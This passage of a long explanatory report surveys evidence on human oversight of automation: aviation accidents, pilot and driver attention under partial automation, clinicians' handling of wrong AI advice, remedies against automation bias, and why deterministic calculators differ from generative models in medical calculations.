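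Blame can also move away from the operator. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over flight 447. It found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both are appealing, and Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

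The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with BEA's account, in which the copilot's inputs turned a brief fault into a stall. Still, if most crews would have doubted the same warning, the remedy was better training and cockpit design. Blaming a single culprit would also be misleading for the 737 MAX. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), and AP's account of their findings includes design, training and maintenance.

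Elish's idea explains who tends to get blamed, but not whether they deserve it. A useful test is whether a competent, attentive person in the same seat would probably have prevented the accident. Such a person probably would have prevented the Tempe crash. This is much less clear for the Lion Air crash, because the crew were trying to counteract software they had never heard of.

### How much skill do pilots lose?

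Accidents can show that a crew lacked skill, but not whether automation had weakened it. Researchers have put ordinary airline pilots in simulators to study that question.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

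A larger study found that hand-flying skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours.

The studies are compatible, because a pilot's skill can be "mostly intact" and still measurably worse than a colleague's. Together they suggest that airlines should not rely on a pilot's long experience, and that pilots should practice diagnosing faults as well as steering. The pilots of Air France 447 had to do both at once. Neither study tested pilots who were surprised in the middle of the night, so both probably understate the difficulty of such an emergency.

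### Do drivers keep watching?

Pilots at least receive regular training and checks. Most drivers who supervise partial automation (Level 2) get neither.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen studies took place on roads and 22 in simulators.

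| What the studies measured | Effect of partial automation | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and other driving-relevant areas | More | 0.51 |
| Side tasks such as using a phone, all studies | Slightly more | 0.28 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | Much more | 0.76 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Mental workload | No significant difference | 0.04 |

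The result for looking away is the strongest. The effect is moderate, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to leave out studies that find no effect. They found signs of it for side tasks and workload. The result for side tasks is also weak because the simulator figure comes from only three groups of participants.

Drivers may be more distracted in everyday driving than they were in the road studies, because an experimenter usually sat in the car and few people would pick up a phone in front of one. Some of the studies also found that drivers became more distracted as they gained experience with the system. However, looking away from the road does not always lead to a crash, and the meta-analysis did not measure crashes.

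Supervising a partially automated car seems to take effort, even though the car does most of the steering. A driver who supervises may therefore be no more rested than one who steers, and may be less likely to see a hazard.

Carmakers try to counter this with driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera pointed at the driver's face to detect inattention. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024, including their monitoring. It judged 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

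Drivers also learn how much inattention a monitoring system allows. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which met the system's requirement but did not prove they were watching the traffic. A camera that tracks drivers' eyes is harder to get around this way.

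Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle ahead. Twenty-one drivers hit it even though they were looking at it, and some had expected the car to avoid it. A monitor that checks whether drivers are looking at the road would miss those who no longer expect to have to act.

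### Hands-free driving under investigation

Several carmakers now let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. NHTSA opened an investigation and widened it in January 2025 to cover about 129,000 cars.

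The agency reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid braking for things that weren't there. Uber's engineers had held back their software's braking for the same reason. In both designs, the person has to catch the hazards that the system is designed not to brake for. A driver can do that only if the carmaker explains plainly which hazards these are, and the driver still remembers them after months in which the car has slowed for other hazards.

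In October 2025 NHTSA also began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's supervised driving system, after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes against traffic. Drivers get less warning of these errors than of a slow drift out of the lane. A car that has stopped correctly at hundreds of red lights gives no sign that it will run the next one until it fails to slow down, when the driver may have a second or two to react.

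### Counting the successes

All these investigations began because oversight had failed, whereas a fault that a crew corrects often leaves no report. Human oversight therefore cannot be judged from accidents alone. Suppose the automation at one airline fails 1,000 times and crews correct it 990 times, while at another it fails 20 times and crews correct it 10 times. Each airline has ten accidents, and the investigation reports might look similar, but crews correct 99% of failures at the first airline and 50% at the second.

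Investigators examine some failures that crews recover from, mainly when people get hurt. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data made a Qantas A330 pitch down violently twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The fault was broadly similar to the one on the 737 MAX, but this crew regained control and landed safely.

Airlines also place observers in the cockpit on normal flights to record what goes wrong and how crews handle it. These observers have found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) at NASA applied that share to the world's 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016. It implies that crews managed a malfunction on about 49 million flights, compared with roughly 300 accidents that involved human error.

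The comparison shows that people are not mainly a source of mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often crews prevent accidents. Many of the malfunctions were minor and would not have caused an accident even if the crew had ignored them. The malfunctions also include ordinary mechanical faults, so the figure doesn't show how often crews correct automation in particular.

Tests of self-driving cars offer a more direct measure, because a company can simulate what its car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona, mostly in 2019. It reported 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and estimated from simulations that the drivers had prevented another 29. The estimate depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and the safety drivers were trained and monitored by their employer. Owners of partly automated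 cars get no such supervision, and no carmaker publishes a comparable count for them.

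## Do clinicians catch the errors of medical AI?

Medical researchers can measure how many AI errors doctors catch and how many they miss. They give doctors advice from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong, and record how often the doctors follow it.

### A diagnostic aid that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to listen to recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (doctors who still work under supervision) and only 11 were experienced physicians.

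The participants first read that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the system's answers so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had broken.

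Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and each recording had only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means they accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time.

Half the participants had to classify each recording by themselves before seeing the system's answer. These unaided judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, so harder recordings don't explain the decline. In the first block, when the system was working well, the participants did worse than the system. From the second block on, the final answers were better than the system's but worse than the unaided judgements.

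Few of them noticed the decline. Only six mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The group that judged first lost confidence in their own unaided judgements sooner than they lost trust in the system, although those judgements had not become worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

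A decline like this is also hard to see from individual cases. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of recordings correctly on her own and never learns the right answers. She would disagree with a 90% accurate system on about three recordings in ten, mostly because of her own mistakes. If the system's accuracy fell to 50%, she would disagree with it on five in ten. She could easily attribute the two extra disagreements to chance or difficult patients.

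Judging first did not protect the participants. In the last block, those who committed to an answer before seeing the system's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first.

The experiment was harder than clinical practice in some ways. Few real systems fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient or order another test. It was also easier in that nobody was tired or in a hurry. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, with the mismatched picture only in the last one, so the study cannot separate the picture's effect from that of the wrong answers. The low rate of noticing is more informative than the exact size of the drop.

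### Wrong advice about single patients

Researchers found a similar weakness in breast screening long before language models. Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with marks from a program that highlights suspicious areas. Half the sets showed a cancer, and the researchers chose many cancers that the program got wrong. These readers found fewer cancers than a second group who saw the same images without the program, and the gap was widest for the cancers the program failed to mark.

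A more recent experiment tested whether experience helps. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
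|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product, so the figures measure how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how many cancers a hospital would miss.

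NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the answers one group received. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with error-free answers. The results may not carry over to ordinary practice, because the errors were deliberate and the patients fictitious, but the doctors had more AI training than most hospitals give.

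*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors with a language model's answers, leaving the model's own errors in place. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

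That study also measured separately how often doctors accepted the model's correct answers and rejected its wrong ones, which an average would combine. Doctors who were wrong switched to the right answer 64% of the time when the model gave it, and doctors who were right kept their answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong. So the doctors weren't just copying the model, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

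The most encouraging experiment concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and how much medication to use to raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

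The AI system did well on ordinary patients but poorly on these. If the doctors had always chosen the one treatment it recommended, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of cases. Doctors who received its advice chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of cases, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The doctors given poor advice often chose a treatment next to the recommended one, such as the same medication with a little more fluid, and these choices were much better than choices further away. Some said the recommendation had made them reconsider the patient's case. But they also picked exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for doctors who hadn't seen it, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor.

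The sepsis doctors may have done better than the heart-sound participants because their advice was a treatment plan, which they could adjust if it was roughly right, rather than a yes-or-no answer. They also had a full case to reason about, with vital signs, test results and earlier treatments, while the heart-sound participants had only a short recording.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a conference at which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI system outperformed most of them, but on average its help did not make them more accurate, because they gave its output too little weight. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans. Most of their errors involved a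 form of aortic stenosis that is hard to recognise, and these errors persisted even when the AI indicated the correct diagnosis. A hospital that only told its doctors to be more sceptical of AI could therefore cause as many errors as it prevented.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

All these experiments took a few hours at most. Routine use could also change how well doctors work when the AI is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths in the bowel while the doctor moves the camera.

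The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Patients of doctors who find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

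The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have changed a habit, such as searching less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if three months of part-time AI use had erased what they knew. A changed habit would be just as bad for a patient at the time, but probably easier to reverse.

The drop in detection could also have causes unrelated to AI. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and doctors find less when they are rushed. The detection rate with AI in the second period is the hardest result to explain by deskilling. It was 25.3%, also below the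 earlier 28.4%, although the software should have raised it, so something else may have lowered detection for everyone.

The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline. A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then testing all of them without it.

### Using AI to direct a doctor's attention

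In most of the experiments above, a doctor sees the AI's answer to a case and decides whether to accept it. Several breast-screening programmes use AI differently, and their results are better.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or screening with AI. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas on the images (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

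*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier report of the trial, cited in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
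| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers are those found between a normal screening result and the next appointment, so they include cancers that screening missed. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit of 18% just met the trial's requirement that AI be no more than 20% worse.

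This is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works at least as well as two radiologists, with far less labour. However, the evidence comes from one country and one round of screening, and AJMC (2026) notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

MASAI counted interval cancers, which would eventually include any cancer that the software scored low and the single radiologist also missed. It did not measure how often radiologists overruled the software's mistakes. The software did not clear anyone by itself, so a wrong low score meant that the woman did not get a second reading. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a wrong suggestion gave the radiologist a false answer to start from.

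German radiologists tested an arrangement even closer to a safety net. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites. The software labelled more than half of the examinations as normal. It showed nothing at first for a small group that it rated as highly suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert that marked the area and prompted a second look.

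The alert appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, about one in 117. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases, slightly less than half, and 204 of these women had cancer. Because the alert is rare and appears only when the software and the radiologist disagree, it gives the radiologist a specific reason to look again, which someone who has to approve every answer doesn't get.

Radiologists in the screening programme also corrected the software. Of the examinations in the AI group that the software had labelled normal, they sent 8,032 for further discussion and found 20 cancers. It is unknown how many other cancers they missed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal label, compared with 30 seconds on those without a label. This saves time, but it means they look least carefully at the examinations that would include any cancers the software missed.

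With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. The study was observational, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. The researchers adjusted for this, but a randomised trial like MASAI is more reliable. More than half of the additional cancers were at the earliest stage, still confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have caused harm.

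A third arrangement keeps the radiologists' and the software's opinions separate for longer. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result, so its errors could not affect their readings. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything.

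Language models can provide a similar safety net. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes one that the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health developed with OpenAI. A model checked the patient's record in the background while the clinician worked. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to open a red alert before continuing, but they made the decision themselves.

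The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. At first, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved, but they responded more often after the clinics began coaching them. They also triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests they were learning from the tool.

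These results deserve some caution, because OpenAI's own researchers took part and the reviewers judged written records, which the tool may have improved more than it improved the care itself. Patients reported similar recoveries whether or not their clinicians had the tool. The study measured how many of the clinicians' errors the tool helped to prevent, but not how many of the tool's errors the clinicians caught.

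Doctors can catch a machine's errors when they already know what the result should be. Speech-recognition software, for example, drafts notes of consultations that the doctor has just held. *For the record*, a review of such systems, reports that human review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

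### Which remedies help doctors catch errors?

A remedy can make doctors more accurate without helping them catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one. A new display makes doctors accept the system's right answers 95% of the time instead of 80%, which adds 12 correct decisions. It also makes them reject its wrong answers 40% of the time instead of 60%, which loses four. Their accuracy rises by eight points, although they catch fewer errors. A better measure of whether doctors catch errors is therefore how often they reject wrong advice.

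**Judging first.** Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's is meant to make them examine the machine's answer more critically. The heart-sound study measured rejection of wrong advice directly and found no benefit. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared judging first with seeing the AI's answer first. They tested 70 clinicians with a version of GPT-4 that listed where it agreed and disagreed with them. Clinicians scored 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant. Without AI they scored 75%.

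The researchers had not planted errors in the AI's advice, so the trial mainly shows that consulting the AI either before or after making a judgment can help when its advice is good. Clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat, and in 48% of the sampled cases the language model's supposedly independent list then contained all three of their diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Because a second opinion is worth less if it repeats the first, a hospital that wants doctors to judge first should keep their answers hidden from the model until it has produced its own.

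Judging first may still be worthwhile to keep doctors in practice, as Schlicker and colleagues point out. The German alerts also let the radiologist judge first, but they appear only when the software disagrees, and they work only if the software is right often enough to justify a second look.

In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the predictions came with explanations, in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was 63.9%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

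Explanations in words are easier to check, and they seem to have improved diagnosis in one trial. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those shown a plain diagnosis.

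The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but its figures don't show this benefit over a plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. The gain came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%) and from radiologists accepting more of its correct answers. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

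The third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, did make matters worse. Radiologists accepted the first item on the list in 80% of the cases where it and its explanation were wrong. A list may make people forget what is missing from it, even though it seems to invite them to think more widely. Similarly, in the sepsis trial, doctors who saw several options did no better than doctors without advice, while those who saw a single recommendation made the best decisions.

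**Sources.** In the dermatology study, doctors rated whether the model's sources supported its answer. When they thought so, they adopted 77% of the model's correct answers that contradicted their own, compared with 34% when they didn't. But they were also less likely to keep their own correct answer when the model gave a wrong one (35%, compared with 92%). The second pair of figures comes from only 48 decisions, and doctors whom the model had already persuaded may have rated its sources more favorably. Still, the pattern suggests that sources make doctors agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right. Sources would help more if something checked that they support the answer before a doctor sees them.

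**Confidence displays** have the most promising trial result of the remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT, and three of its six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average assessment of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

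The doctors in both groups saw equally faulty recommendations, so better error detection is a likely explanation for the gain. But the score covers all six cases, so the gain could also include better use of the three correct recommendations. The traffic light also depends on other models recognising the error. That may be easier with errors researchers inserted than with natural ones, which several models might share.

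General training in AI does not seem to be enough, since the physicians who had completed 20 hours of it still scored lower when given faulty advice. Experience on the job may not make up for this, because Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

A more specific approach is to let people practise with a system that sometimes fails. In the best-known test, which took place outside medicine, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of automated decision aids*) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some wrong diagnoses in training checked more of the evidence before accepting later diagnoses. More checking should help to catch errors, but a laboratory study of 24 people cannot show how many more errors a doctor would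 catch or how long the effect would last. A hospital could find out cheaply by training staff on known failures of its own system and testing them again months later.

None of these remedies would have shown the heart-sound participants that the whole system was deteriorating. Schlicker and colleagues suggest making hospitals and developers partly responsible for detecting such deterioration, since they can look for changes across thousands of patients. They could, for example, compare the system's answers each week with later test results.

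Hospitals could also test reviewers by mixing known errors into their work and recording how many they catch, as Neely (2026) proposes in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Airports do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A hospital would need a reliable way to withdraw each planted error before it affected a patient, which is easier with a batch of stored scans than in an emergency department.

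## When is a deterministic tool a better choice than a generative model?

People miss many of a machine's errors, so designers should also try to reduce the number it makes, partly by choosing the right kind of machine. A hospital that needs to calculate a drug dose, for example, could use a calculator program or a language model. Determinism by itself guarantees very little, although it makes the calculator seem safer.

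### Four properties that people confuse

- A **repeatable** system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
- A **correct** system gives the right output.
- A **predictable** system behaves in ways a person can foresee, even on inputs nobody has tried.
- An **explainable** system lets a person find out why it gave a particular output.

A deterministic tool is repeatable by definition, but it may lack the other three properties. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked 55 medical calculators that researchers use to test language models and found more than 20 errors. In one program, which scores the severity of a patient's coexisting diseases, a misspelled field name meant that liver disease never counted, so every patient with it scored too low. Another program converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent morphine dose using a factor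 of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which understated the dose about eighteenfold.

A single test on a patient with liver disease would have exposed the misspelling, but somebody has to think of running it.

A system can also be predictable without being repeatable. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at random. No two runs follow the same path, but the owner can count on the robot to cover the whole floor.

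Engineers can make a language model give the same output every time for the same input if they are willing to run it more slowly. Cummings therefore goes too far in writing that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, give a different output every time they run, even with the same input.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model's software normally picks each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable fragment, so the same question should get the same answer every time. In practice the answers often differ, and the AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in 2025.

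The variation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of any number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server processes questions from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. To save time, the server's software adds numbers in a different order for small batches than for large ones. The same question can therefore produce slightly different probabilities for the next fragment of text at busy and quiet times. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest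 of the answer then continues from that different fragment.

Researchers at Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got identical results each time. They found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, was not the cause of the varying results.

They then asked an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When they fixed the order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, their fastest version of this method took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

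According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size or the number or type of processors can change a model's accuracy as well as its wording. Models that reason at length are especially vulnerable, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

Fixing the order of addition makes a model repeatable but no more correct. If the model had the wrong birthplace for Feynman, it would give the same wrong answer 1,000 times. The model would also remain unpredictable, because a rephrased question is a new input and could get a different answer. Its answers would still be hard to explain, because nobody can trace them through billions of numbers the way an accountant can trace a total through a spreadsheet.

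An auditor can learn what a model answered from a saved copy. But to find out whether a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had been ten years younger, the auditor has to rerun the same version of the model with only the age changed. If the model's answers vary even for identical inputs, a single rerun is weak evidence of whether age made the difference.

### Calculations with and without a calculator

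Medical calculations are a good way to compare deterministic tools with generative models because each calculation has an exact rule. The best-known test, MedCalc-Bench, has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators (*Medmarks*, 2026). For each question, a model must work out a value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes. It has to find the right facts in the notes, supply the formula and do the arithmetic.

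Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, ran a similar comparison over 10,000 trials. Purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for systems based on LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT models, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

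In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated the reading from the arithmetic. They had GPT-5.5 write a small program for each of 55 medical calculators from its published rule, test it on eight examples and repair it if necessary. A much smaller model then read each patient's notes and filled in a form, and the program calculated the result. This arrangement got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 69.5% when the researchers trained the same small model to answer directly.

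The arrangement still gave 146 wrong answers. In 80 of them, the small model had misread the notes. For example, it did not infer that a patient taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, had the condition, so his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. In the other 66, the model had read the notes correctly, but the program had an error. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it would mistake hydrocortisone for cortisone for every patient on the drug. In one case, it gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

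The programs' quality depended on how GPT-5.5 wrote them. When Zhong and colleagues gave the programs perfect inputs, the answers were right 94.9% of the time. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the published rules or making repairs were right only 74.5% of the time. Another project, *AgentMD*, used a language model to write more than 2,000 calculators from summaries of medical papers, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. A hospital shouldn't use such programs without expert review. But an expert needs to review each version of a program only once, whereas each new answer a model works out needs its own check.

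Some of the benefit of a calculator comes from supplying the formula. When Krohn-Grimberghe included the formula in the question and left the rest to the model, one mid-range model's accuracy rose from 52% to about 82%. Doctors look up complicated formulas too, so failing to recall one is a poor reason to conclude that a model cannot do the task.

A calculator helps only if the model uses it. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models vague requests, a database of patient records and a set of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 33.9% accuracy on the calculations, and models tended to avoid the tools. This setup is closer to hospital work than older tests, which often tell the model which calculator to use. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) points out that a real patient may need several calculators, and the doctor may not name any of them. When the hospital knows in advance which calculation it needs, a designer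 can have ordinary software always run the calculator instead of leaving that choice to the model.

### Late-2026 models without a calculator

The best current models make far fewer calculation errors. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, October 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists do, such as working out how long to run a radiation beam. The models had every input they needed but no calculator or other tools. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 99.3% and 100%. The weakest, the small open model Gemma 3 27B, scored 33.3%.

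The test marked nine of the four best models' 2,100 answers wrong. Four of the nine followed the published guidance on points where the test question departed from it or was unclear, so only five were real errors, or about one in 420. At that rate, a hospital that relied on these models for 10,000 such calculations a year would expect about 24 errors. Three of the five errors made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. These three occurred in beam calibration calculations, where one mistake can affect every patient treated with that beam until someone measures it again.

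Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% overall, but for one type of treatment it left out a correction for distance from the radiation source in 19 of 20 calculations. This error would give patients 3% to 6.5% too much radiation. When Nusrat asked the model to reason for longer, it still left out the correction in 14 of 20. So a generative model can be consistently wrong too, and a physicist who asked it the same question three times might take matching answers as confirmation.

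Nusrat did not test the same models with a calculator, so the results don't show how much a calculator would still help. The best models now seem to need one mainly to prevent occasional errors. A calculator is still worth using where one exists, because it costs almost nothing to run and the errors can be large.

### The case against generative models in dangerous settings

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who teaches at George Mason University, wants governments to ban generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can predict when a model will hallucinate, or present invented information as fact.

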